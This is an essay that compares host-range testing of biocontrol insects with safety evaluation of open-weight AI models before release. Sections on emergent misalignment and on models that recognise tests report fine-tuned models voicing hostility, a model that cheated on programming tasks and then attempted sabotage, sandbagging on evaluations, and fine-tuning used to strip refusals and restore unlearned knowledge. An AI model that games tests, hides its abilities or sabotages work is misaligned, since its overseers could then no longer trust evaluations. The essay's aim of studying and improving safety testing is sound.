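AI developers usually choose what to test by starting from a possible harm. Tse and colleagues cite threat modelling, which means working out who might do damage with a model and how, as one of the most established ways to identify risks. Their framework accompanies a more general one by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that sets limits for cyber offence, biological threats, chemical threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

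This is closer to the old crop lists than to Wapshere's method, because each area is on the list for the damage people fear there. That is partly justified. An insect might harm any plant it can live on, whereas most of what a model can do is harmless, so evaluators don't need to test all of it. But a list of feared harms gives them no way to judge capabilities that aren't on it.

The list of capabilities to test also depends heavily on who draws it up. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the areas tracked under its *Preparedness Framework*. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations, which a company can enforce on a model it hosts. A developer that publishes weights can't count on either, so it can't safely borrow a closed developer's list without checking why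 each capability was left out.

Tse and colleagues adopt the general framework's limits but deliberately leave loss of control out of the risks they identify for open-weight release. They see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than a closed release does, and they would add it if such evidence appeared. That is a reasonable way to keep a document up to date, but it works less well for models published before then, because a bad result from later testing would come too late to stop their release.

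### What could stand in for relatedness

A tester with a good family tree of plants can draw conclusions about species she has not tested. To do the same for untested capabilities, model evaluators would need some measure of how close one capability is to another.

Benchmark scores are an obvious place to look, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across models. In late 2025, Burnham, at Epoch AI, also found one dominant factor of general ability, along with a weaker one on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out because they were better at long computer tasks than their mathematics and vision scores would suggest.

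A common factor this strong works poorly as a family tree, because if every capability is closely related to every other, evaluators never reach one distant enough to stop testing. The factor is more useful for deciding when to retest. When a model's general scores jump, evaluators should expect its dangerous capabilities to have risen too, and test them all again. The factor predicts individual areas only roughly. For example, open models' lag on cyber differs from their overall lag. These correlations also describe models as their developers trained them, but an attacker can fine-tune a model on one subject alone.

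Shared training data would be closer to real ancestry, and there is some evidence that it matters. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. So at least some dangerous knowledge comes from identifiable sources. But Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not established which content leads to which capabilities, and that a filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt. Outside evaluators also rarely see the training data.

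Shared skills are probably the most promising substitute. Tse and colleagues ask developers to pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone could cause a given harm. If attacking a company network requires a model to keep track of a plan over many hours, then an improvement in long software projects is a reason to repeat the hacking tests, even if nobody trained the model to hack. This is like choosing test plants by their glucosinolates, and it has the same drawback, which is that somebody has to identify the relevant characteristic first.

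### Narrow training with distant effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in areas that seem far removed from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. An evaluator who knew about the fine-tuning and tested only the model's code would have missed this.

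The rate was only about 6% on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect also depended on the apparent intent behind the code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model did not become hostile elsewhere, even though the code was the same.

Later work made it harder to dismiss the result as a quirk of one dataset. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, at rates of up to 40%, and in models small enough to run on a phone. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found something similar in a more realistic setting. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, then attempted sabotage in other work. After ordinary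 safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an AI agent, so the tests that resembled its safety training missed the problem.

A plausible explanation comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, who found a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" that became stronger in the misaligned models. If that is right, insecure code and hostile advice are closely related despite their different subjects, because both fit the same sort of character. The team could also restore good behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. This is encouraging for a developer, but once the weights are public, it helps only if whoever holds the altered copy wants to repair it.

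These experiments concern how a model behaves, and they don't show that training on insecure code makes a model better at biology. The closest evidence about capabilities comes from attempts to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. This training brought the knowledge back, so the methods had hidden it rather than removed it.

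### Rules that work without a family tree

Weed specialists can defend dropping distantly related safeguard species from their tests because, in more than a century of field records, lasting attacks on other plants have mostly been on the weed's close relatives. Model evaluators have no comparable record, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that training in one area can change a model's behavior in distant ones. Evaluators should therefore keep some tests in areas that seem unrelated to anything the developer changed, and repeat them after each round of adversarial fine-tuning.

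Developers can also state a rule for which areas to test. For example, a developer might test every area in which a written threat model depends on a skill the model could supply, along with every other area that depends on the same skill. Tse and colleagues already propose a rule for retesting after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or type of release. A stated rule for which areas to test lets outsiders check whether a missing test was an oversight. It won't make the list complete, but it makes it harder to leave out an area because the result might be awkward.

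Evaluators need to write down a stopping rule before they see the results, when nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient. If a fine-tuned model does unexpectedly well in one area, they could add tests that rely on the same skill, and stop only when a full round of added tests finds nothing new. The mustard-family weevil shows that such a rule can end the search too soon, which is another reason to keep a few tests of distant capabilities.

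Finally, developers can publish what they did not test, and why. The Florida researchers explained why they had left out the Caribbean relative, so anyone who thinks a biocontrol agent could reach Puerto Rico can now object. Unlike in biocontrol, a published list of untested areas could help attackers, but only a little, because anyone with the weights can already run their own tests. Defenders would gain more, since they could start testing those areas before someone exploited them.

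## Testing what is possible and testing what is likely

Once testers have chosen their plants, they must decide how to offer them to the insect. A beetle that eats a native thistle when it has nothing else may ignore that thistle when the target weed is also in the cage. Testing the thistle alone helps establish the beetle's fundamental host range, all the species on which it can feed and develop when it has no alternative. Testing the thistle alongside the weed is an attempt to predict the ecological host range, the species the beetle uses in the field. Model evaluators face a similar choice between testing a model as its developer will publish it and testing what someone else could turn it into.

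### Ways to offer an insect a plant

In a no-choice test, the insect gets only the non-target plant. For greyspine, the invented thistle, testers might seal newly hatched beetle larvae in a cage with a potted wavyleaf thistle and count how many reach adulthood. They would put other larvae on greyspine to check that the insects were healthy and to provide a comparison. In another version, testers shut females in with the wavyleaf thistle and count the eggs.

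In *To release or not to release?*, a talk on New Zealand's weed programmes, Paynter says that no-choice starvation tests on larvae identify the fundamental host range, the plants an insect can live on, with close to 100% reliability. The tests tend to overstate the risk in the field, because a caged larva doesn't have to find the plant and its mother never had to choose it. Larvae of the ragwort flea beetle could live on *Senecio wairauensis*, a New Zealand native related to ragwort, yet Paynter reports no sign of attack on that plant since the beetle's release in 1983. A regulator who relied on the no-choice result alone would have blocked a very successful programme.

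Testers developed choice tests to avoid such false alarms. They put the weed and the non-target plant in one cage and record where the insects feed or lay their eggs. This is more natural, since a wild insect usually has the weed nearby, but it can miss real risks. An insect may ignore a plant that it would eat if the weed were out of reach. If the programme succeeds, the weed will become scarce, and a choice test doesn't cover that situation.

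Many female insects cannot mature their eggs until they have fed on pollen or sap from a suitable plant. In egg-development tests, testers keep young females on the non-target plant alone and check whether eggs develop. If larvae can grow on a plant but females can't mature eggs there, the insect will probably not sustain a population without the weed. Hinz and colleagues recommend the test for especially critical plants because it helps distinguish likely spillover from possible sustained attack. The test could be falsely reassuring if females in the field get the missing food from a third plant.

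In open-field tests, researchers grow the plants outdoors without cages, usually in the agent's native range, where the insects can search, choose and fly away. Paynter says specialists consider these tests the most reliable, but they are costly and often impractical. Some countries have refused permission to grow important New Zealand test plants, and many of New Zealand's clematis species grow poorly in Britain. An open-field test can also have the same flaw as a choice test if the weed is growing in the same plot. To avoid this, some researchers remove the weed partway through and watch whether the insects leave or settle on nearby plants.

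### Beetles that ate eggplant in cages

Researchers proposed three leaf beetles to control two foreign nightshades in South Africa. In the laboratory, all three developed on cultivated eggplant and on several native nightshades. A rule that rejects any insect able to live on a valued plant would have ended the programme there.

The researchers argued from field records instead. Nobody had recorded the beetles as pests of eggplant in their native range, even though the crop grows there. South Africa released the beetles, and one of the three, *Leptinotarsa texana*, is now very abundant and does heavy, widespread damage to silverleaf nightshade. Hinz and colleagues know of a single attack by this species on eggplant, in a private patch.

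This is good evidence for eggplant, because growers watch their crops and have good reason to report a beetle that strips them. It is weaker for the native South African nightshades. Hinz and colleagues make the general point that a survey in an insect's home range cannot cover plants that grow only where people plan to release it. Few people inspect wild nightshades, so the absence of later reports is also weaker evidence.

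### Why four clearances were wrong

The four false negatives that Hinz and colleagues found had different causes.

New Zealand released a seed-feeding beetle in 1987 to control Scotch broom. In tests two years earlier, the females had laid no eggs on tagasaste, a fodder tree from the Canary Islands. In 1999, people found the beetles emerging from tagasaste. The tree starts flowering before broom does, so beetles that leave hibernation early find tagasaste in flower but no broom. New Zealand's quarantine testers had offered tagasaste only alongside broom, so their result did not apply to the weeks before broom flowers.

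The choice design may not be the whole explanation, though. When researchers repeated the tests in 2001 and 2002, beetles from New Zealand and from the original British site laid eggs on tagasaste even with broom present. The researchers suspected that the first testers had used too few beetles, or had influenced them by keeping them only on broom beforehand. The first tests included only two replicates with tagasaste. If beetles accept a plant in 30% of trials, neither of two trials will show acceptance about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 trials with no acceptances.

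The second case was a gall wasp that South Africa released in 1982 against an Australian wattle. In choice tests, females had tried to lay eggs in the buds of blackwood, a related tree with commercial uses, but no galls formed. When the wasps later became exceptionally numerous, underdeveloped galls briefly appeared on blackwood. Hinz and colleagues are not sure why the tests missed this. The lack of a no-choice test might explain it, or the wasp might attack blackwood only during outbreaks.

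Tests of the gorse pod moth used British moths, but the moths New Zealand released in 1992 included the offspring of Portuguese moths, which later proved to do better than British ones on plants other than gorse. The moth's flight period also doesn't match the flowering of gorse in New Zealand. The moth now develops on Scotch broom, French broom, tree lupin and a species of *Lotus*, all introduced plants.

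In India, a leaf beetle intended to control the weed parthenium did not feed on sunflowers at all in tests, but after release it ate their young leaves. Researchers found that wind had carried parthenium pollen onto the sunflowers and that the pollen stimulated the beetles to feed. The larvae could not develop on sunflower, and the feeding faded as the weed declined, with no loss of yield.

Hinz and colleagues advise testers to prefer no-choice tests and to release only the population they tested. No-choice tests would probably have revealed the risk from the seed beetle, and releasing only the tested population would have kept out the Portuguese moths. Neither measure would have revealed the risk to sunflowers unless testers had dusted the plants with pollen.

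### From survival rates to a risk score

If no-choice tests flag too many plants, regulators need to know how well an agent must do on a plant in a cage before it becomes a threat outside. Paynter, Fowler and colleagues (2015), in *Relative performance on test and target plants in laboratory tests*, used a simple ratio to predict this:

relative performance = performance on the test plant / performance on the target weed

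Performance can mean the share of larvae that survive or the number of eggs females lay. Paynter's talk covers 23 agents in New Zealand and 38 pairings of an agent with a plant on which it could develop. For each pairing, the researchers determined whether the agent attacked the plant in the field.

| Laboratory measure | Lowest score with any attack | Lowest score with sustained attack |
|---|---|---|
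| Larval survival, no-choice | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Egg-laying, no-choice | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Egg-laying, choice | 0.06 | No significant relationship |
| Survival × egg-laying, both no-choice | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The low score for choice tests came from two seed-feeders, the broom beetle and the gorse pod moth. Without seed-feeders, the lowest score at which any attack occurred rises to 0.57. Paynter concludes that choice tests are unsuitable for insects like these, because the weed's flowers and seeds may not be available when the insects need them. The last row multiplies two scores because an insect has to lay eggs on a plant and its young have to survive there.

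Suppose 40 of 50 beetle larvae survive on greyspine and 18 of 50 on wavyleaf thistle. The survival score is 0.36 / 0.80 = 0.45, which is above the cut-off of 0.34, so the thistle looks at risk. Now suppose each female lays 60 eggs when shut in with greyspine and 24 when shut in with the thistle. The egg-laying score is 0.40 and the combined score is 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, which is below its cut-off of 0.33, so the beetle that failed on survival alone now passes. The combined score has the better rationale, but testers should choose the measure in advance. They also need enough larvae, because with 50 on the thistle, sampling error alone can put the survival score anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.6.

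These cut-offs are the lowest scores at which anyone had seen an attack, so a single new case could lower them. Most of the attacks in the data were on introduced relatives of the weeds. None was a serious attack on a native plant or a crop, which is the harm regulators fear most, so nobody can be sure that the same cut-offs would hold for it. New Zealand's regulators have still used the method. They approved a leaf beetle to control the weed tutsan, even though it could develop on tutsan's native relatives in the laboratory, because its combined scores on those plants were well below the cut-off.

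### What refusal tests leave out

The easiest safety test for a model is to send it harmful requests and count how often it refuses. Like a choice test, this measures a preference and reveals little about what happens when that preference no longer operates. Users can also retry a refused request, as AISI's testers did with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model complies with one harmful request in 100, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

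In an adversarial fine-tuning test, evaluators retrain the model as a capable attacker might and then measure what it can do. They first train it to stop refusing requests, and they may also train it to get better at the dangerous subject. This second step has no equivalent in a no-choice test, where researchers take food away from an insect but don't train it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much the two approaches can differ. They used eight methods to make a small open-weight model from Meta unlearn hazardous biology, which gave them 65 models, including one version from another team. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering with the models' weights or internal activity.

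The original model answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. The most successful unlearning method cut this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack on the resulting model raised the score only to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. AISI also contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. But all these models descend from the same small model, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 unrelated models would be.

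Che and colleagues also found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. This suggests that evaluators may not need to try every known attack if they choose a few that differ from one another. Those few would have to include fine-tuning, because the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks differed from the rest.

Few developers report such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They add that there is no standard procedure and that results can vary greatly with the training data and settings. A developer could therefore run a weak fine-tuning test, perhaps unintentionally, and report finding nothing.

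### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing it. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could train an existing model further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. To simulate the attacker, the team used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

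The team covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve AI systems, but the team left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level and that extra fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

The first round of training brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. On a test of long-form questions about biological threats, the version OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

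The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models performed about the same on average.

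Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. It scored below o3, and every model failed all the exercises on simulated networks unless the testers gave hints. gpt-oss had not been refusing the hacking tasks, so the first round of training had no hidden ability to uncover. Most of its failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The team tried several other ways to improve its scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

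Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but did not fine-tune them. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what an attacker could get out of those models. This omission is cautious for showing that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, often by a small margin, and fine-tuning the rivals would probably have narrowed its lead. The omission matters more for absolute risk, because it is not very reassuring that gpt-oss is only slightly more dangerous than its rivals when the study did not measure how dangerous those rivals could become.

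Wallace and colleagues list other limits. Their training sets were small and had gaps, their software for running the model as an AI agent was simple, and they did not try to restore the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack.

They also ran the tests on a near-final version of the model. They say its capabilities were similar to the published model's, which is plausible, but the gorse pod moth is a reason to check. Checking is easier for a developer than for an entomologist, because a developer can publish exactly the file it tested.

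OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the adversarial fine-tuning, because it said the fine-tuning takes so many resources. One of them, the independent evaluator METR (2025), made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Its model card lists which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. This is more openness than most developers offer, but the time limit meant that a reviewer could not have asked for three more months of work on the attack.

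Comparing fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 is much like calculating a relative-performance score, with o3 in place of the target weed, but it lacks the cut-off. New Zealand's researchers could derive theirs from the field because they knew which plants the released insects had attacked. OpenAI had no record of harms from earlier models to calibrate its scores against, so the comparison relies on its judgement that o3 was safe enough.

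### Inkling and later tests

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a general-purpose open-weight model released on 15 July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how it tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It ran internal tests for harmful knowledge and behaviour, gave four outside organisations early access, and carried out a fine-tuning study. Of these organisations, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

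For the fine-tuning study, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. It found that these versions gave no new help with the tasks, and judged both models comparable to existing open-weight ones. The company concluded from this and the other results that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

As described, this is a milder test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines trained its models to stop refusing, whereas OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to become better at biology and hacking. If a model shows little dangerous ability once its refusals are gone, it may be that it could gain that ability with a little more training, or that it couldn't. Only training like OpenAI's can tell which. Thinking Machines' post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how close the models came to any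 limit. The company calls safety testing an imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the world, and expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

Tse and colleagues report that later in 2026, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it published the weights. If a developer gave such partners access to the weights, they could run their own fine-tuning tests instead of only reviewing the developer's.

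### Is a fine-tuning test an upper bound?

Tse and colleagues say that ordinary prompt tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". They are right about prompt tests, but tampering tests do not give an upper bound in the strict sense. Let C(*a*) be what a model can do after attack *a*. Then

highest C(*a*) among the attacks tested ≤ highest C(*a*) among all possible attacks.

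Trying another attack can raise the lower bound on the true maximum but can never reduce it. So a fine-tuning test gives a higher lower bound than a prompt test does, and the true maximum may be higher still. Che and colleagues make a more limited claim, that fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve. Their results support this, with a few exceptions, but don't show that one fine-tuning attack sets a limit on what a better one could do.

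A good practical argument still supports treating OpenAI's result as a ceiling. The team had a leading laboratory's training methods, a large budget and specialist data, and very few attackers in 2025 could have matched all of these. If OpenAI's staff could not make gpt-oss as dangerous as o3, a small criminal group probably couldn't either.

But the ceiling has to account for attackers more capable than the typical one. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run. One capable group willing to share its work therefore matters more than thousands of less capable ones.

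The ceiling also has to hold for as long as people keep the weights. An attacker in 2028 will have training methods, data and agent software that OpenAI's team did not have in 2025. If gpt-oss failed the hacking tests mainly because it used its time badly and stopped early, better agent software might raise its scores without further training in hacking. Wallace and colleagues say that more elaborate agent software could have improved their results, and that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum.

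Better open models will probably have made gpt-oss obsolete by 2028, but that defence works only if developers keep publishing them. If they stop because the models have become too dangerous, the last model they published will remain the best one available to attackers, and people will keep finding ways to make it more capable. Underestimating the worst case would matter most for that model.

A no-choice test is more credible as an upper bound than a test of a model's capabilities. An insect's abilities change slowly, and starvation is about as strong a reason to eat as it will ever have, so insects usually feed less in the field than in the cage. The Indian sunflowers are an exception, because the feeding depended on pollen that the testers had not supplied. Such surprises seem to be rare with insects but should be expected with models, because many people are working on new ways to improve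 what a model can do.

Fine-tuning tests can also overstate the risk, for much the same reason that no-choice tests do. Most people who download a model will never spend a million dollars on misusing it, and a high score on a harmless stand-in task doesn't mean that someone could carry out the attack. The same result can therefore overestimate what is likely while underestimating what is possible. In biological control, testers can usually establish what is possible and are mostly uncertain about what will happen in the field, whereas model evaluators are uncertain about both.

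Developers can make a fine-tuning result much more useful by stating which attacker, budget and date it applies to, as Wallace and colleagues largely did. They can also leave a safety margin. Che and colleagues cite engineers' practice of designing buildings to bear several times their intended load, and Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Neither group says how large the margin should be. Evaluators could estimate it by comparing a developer's fine-tuned scores at release with the best scores anyone gets from the same weights a year or two later. After a dozen releases, they would have some idea of how much such tests usually underestimate what a model can do.

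### Models that recognise tests

Frontier models also increasingly distinguish tests from normal use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. A test of dangerous skills will understate the abilities of a model that recognises the test and holds back, and overstate those of a model that looks up the answers. To stop models looking up answers, OpenAI's team blocked websites that contained solutions to the hacking exercises, and they saw no cheating.

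Fine-tuning gives some protection against a model that deliberately underperforms, because the training rewards it for doing well on the tasks where it might hide its ability. The speed of improvement is also informative. Che and colleagues found that a very small amount of fine-tuning could restore knowledge a model seemed to have lost. A sudden jump like that suggests the ability was already there, while slow improvement looks more like learning. Evaluators could therefore publish scores throughout fine-tuning as well as at the end.

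The protection is only partial, since a model might learn to do well on the training tasks and still hold back on a test that looks different. Apollo Research's work on Inkling included checks of whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Running such checks on the fine-tuned versions too would make sense, because developers rely on those versions' scores when deciding whether to release the weights.

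## Harms that were foreseen or left out of the assessment

A test can be accurate and the release can still go wrong, because people have to judge how much damage the result implies and whether that damage is acceptable. This happened with two seed-feeding weevils, the only biocontrol agents known to threaten whole populations of a native plant in the area of release. Before each release, people knew that the weevil could feed on the native thistles or their close relatives.

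### What people knew about *Rhinocyllus*

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a European weevil whose larvae live inside thistle flower heads and destroy the developing seeds. Practitioners began releasing it in North America in 1968 against musk thistle and other Eurasian weeds, mostly of the genus *Carduus*. The native thistles at risk belong to a related genus, *Cirsium*, which has more than 90 species in North America.

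Researchers had already found the weevil on both *Carduus* and *Cirsium* thistles in Europe. *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* (Louda, Pemberton and colleagues, 2003) reports that its hosts there included seven of nine *Carduus* species and four of 17 *Cirsium* species. If the same share of 90 North American *Cirsium* species were suitable, the weevil would have about 21 native hosts. By 2001, researchers had recorded it on 22. The close match is partly luck, since nobody had examined every native species, but the European field surveys did give a fair idea of how many native species the weevil would use.

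The laboratory results also gave reason for concern. Adult weevils with no alternative ate the leaves of 12 of 16 European thistles. Testers offered them only one North American species, wavyleaf thistle, and the weevils accepted its leaves inconsistently. Leaves were an odd choice for the test, because the larvae do their damage in the flower heads. A separate test of egg-laying and larval growth included no North American plants, but the weevil completed its development on all four European thistles, two of them *Cirsium*.

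Researchers still expected little harm. The weevil preferred musk thistle, its larvae died more often on *Cirsium*, and the native thistles seemed too sparse to support many weevils. There was also little reason to check. Hinz and colleagues note that testers did not have to include native species in the 1960s, and according to Louda and colleagues, some ranchers saw any damage to native thistles as a bonus.

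Signs soon appeared that the weevil was attacking native thistles. In Montana, a researcher found eggs on 22–41% of the wavyleaf thistles growing among musk thistle. In California, the weevil developed on 17 native species, three of them rare, and some weevils from native thistles were larger than those from the weeds. *Population Growth of Rhinocyllus conicus* (Louda, 1998) quotes a 1984 assessment by Zwölfer and Harris, who had studied the weevil closely. They found it "difficult to present a convincing argument" that native thistles would escape damage, but added that the effects in Canada had been negligible in practice.

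People kept moving the weevil freely around the United States until August 2000, when the Department of Agriculture removed it from the list of insects pre-approved to cross state lines. iBiocontrol's *musk thistle head weevil Rhinocyllus conicus* page now lists it as approved in Canada but not in the United States.

### What happened to Platte thistle

Platte thistle grows mainly in the Sand Hills, a region of sandy prairie in Nebraska. Each plant flowers once and dies. It does not spread by its roots, and its seeds do not survive in the soil from year to year, so the next generation depends on the current year's seeds.

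Researchers had been studying the insects in the thistle's flower heads since 1977, so they had a rare record from before the weevil attacked it. They first found the weevil, *Rhinocyllus*, in 1993, about 20 years after its release in Nebraska. By 1996, a flower head with weevils produced about five viable seeds, compared with about 35 in a similar head without them.

*Demographic and evolutionary impacts of native and invasive insect herbivores* (Rose, Louda and Rees, 2005) used 11 years of data to estimate how this affected the population's growth rate, λ, the number by which the population multiplies each year. λ would be 1.38 without any insects and 1.05 with only the native ones, which still allows slow growth. With the weevil as well, λ fell below 1 in every year after 1995. A population whose λ stays below 1 eventually dies out.

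They estimated a plant's seed production as

seeds = exp(0.37 + 2.02*x* − 0.02*e* − 1.96*D*),

where *x* is the logarithm of the plant's root-crown diameter, *e* is the number of weevil eggs on it and *D* is the damage from native insects. Each egg costs the plant about 2% of its seeds, so 35 eggs cost it half. How the weevils distribute their eggs therefore matters a lot. If every plant gets 35 eggs, the population loses half its seeds. If the same eggs all land on a tenth of the plants, those plants lose nearly everything, but the population loses only about 10%.

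The weevil lays most of its eggs on a few plants. Allowing for this, Rose and colleagues estimated that by 2002 it had reduced the number of Platte thistles the site could sustain by up to 69%. The estimate would have been up to 95% if the eggs had been spread evenly. They concluded that the weevil could drive Platte thistle extinct. This assumes that attacks continue at the same level, but field observations suggested that attacks on individual plants were declining as the thistle became scarce.

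### Why a correct preference test misled people

One possible explanation was that the weevil had evolved a taste for native thistles. In *Re-test of Rhinocyllus conicus host specificity, and the prediction of ecological risk*, Arnett and Louda (2002) checked this by repeating the early tests with weevils whose ancestors had lived in North America for 28 generations. They put two mating pairs in each of 32 cages with a branch of musk thistle and a branch of Platte thistle. Weevils laid eggs on musk thistle in 93% of the cages and on Platte thistle in 68%. They laid significantly more eggs on musk thistle, and their larvae grew better on it.

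The weevil still preferred musk thistle, as the original testers had correctly found. But musk thistle doesn't grow in the Sand Hills prairie, so a weevil that arrives there has only native thistles to choose from.

Wavyleaf thistle, the only native plant tested, also gave little guidance about the risk to Platte thistle. Louda found that wavyleaf flowers three to four weeks later than Platte thistle, after much of the weevil's egg-laying, and that far fewer weevils developed on it. Platte thistle flowers at about the same time as musk thistle, so a tester who compared flowering dates would have had good reason to try it.

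The danger may be even greater for Pitcher's thistle, a close relative of Platte thistle that grows on dunes around the Great Lakes and is federally listed as threatened. Louda, Rand and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluation of ecological risk to populations of a threatened plant*, found no significant difference in the weevil's preference for Pitcher's thistle and musk thistle. They then modelled what would happen if it laid eggs on Pitcher's thistle as often as it did on Platte thistle. The growth rate fell from 0.9897 to 0.8686. The time a shrinking population takes to halve is

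halving time = ln 2 / (−ln λ),

which fell from 66.9 years to 4.9. This was a forecast rather than a measurement of damage in the wild, but it shows how little extra seed loss a population can absorb when it is already shrinking slowly.

The weevil also attacks *Cirsium ownbeyi*, another rare native thistle, but a Colorado population remained stable over eight years despite damage to its flowers. A list of the plants an agent can eat is therefore a poor guide to which populations will shrink.

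### *Larinus*, a second weevil with better tests

The standards of the 1960s are harder to blame for *Larinus carlinae* (*L. planus* in older papers). Testers considered it then and found that it accepted all six European *Cirsium* species they offered. Its diet was broader than that of *Rhinocyllus*, so nobody officially introduced it. It reached the north-eastern United States by accident, where researchers found it in 1971.

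Canadian researchers later considered the weevil for use against Canada thistle, a European weed despite its name. A. S. McClay tested it on five native thistles using the methods of the day. The weevils seemed to eat less of the native plants, but the difference was not statistically significant. Females laid eggs and larvae grew on two of the native species, Flodman's and wavyleaf thistle, but no new adults emerged. McClay concluded that the weevil was "unlikely to form significant populations" on native thistles. Canada released it in 1990, and American agencies spread it through six western states over the following decade.

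In 1999, researchers found the weevil *Larinus planus* in Colorado on Tracy's thistle, an uncommon native. *Unexpected Ecological Effects of Distributing the Exotic Weevil, Larinus planus (F.)* (Louda and O'Brien, 2002) reports that the weevil was in 74% of the thistle's flower heads. Those heads averaged 1.1 viable seeds, compared with 45.9 in heads without the weevil. Canada thistle growing nearby showed no sign of the weevil. At that altitude, Tracy's thistle flowers while the weevil is laying its eggs, and Canada thistle flowers later.

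Tracy's thistle is a variety of wavyleaf thistle, one of the species McClay had tested. The larvae did better in the field than in the cage, although cage tests usually exaggerate the danger.

*Larinus* has also reached Pitcher's thistle. Havens, Jolls and colleagues estimated that the weevil reduced the growth rate of two populations by 10–12% (*Effects of a non-native biocontrol weevil, Larinus planus, and other emerging threats*, 2012). In their models, this brought extinction forward from 24 years to 13 in Michigan and from eight years to five in Indiana. The Indiana population was in serious trouble even without the weevil, so removing it would not have been enough to save the population.

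### Ignoring, misjudging and not valuing

These histories contain three different mistakes, and better testing would correct only one of them.

People ignored a known harm when they kept moving *Rhinocyllus* to new areas after researchers had found it on rare native thistles in California. They would have learned little from another cage test. They lacked a rule requiring someone to stop, or at least to explain why they were continuing.

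The tests showed that *Larinus* would lay eggs on native thistles, and McClay reported this but underestimated the harm that would follow. In *Invasiveness of some biological control insects and adequacy of their ecological risk*, Louda, Arnett and colleagues (2003) conclude from both weevils that thorough tests can identify the plants an insect can use but cannot reliably predict the effect on those plants' populations. To predict that effect, researchers also need to know factors such as whether a shortage of seed limits the plant's population, when the plant flowers and whether the weed grows nearby.

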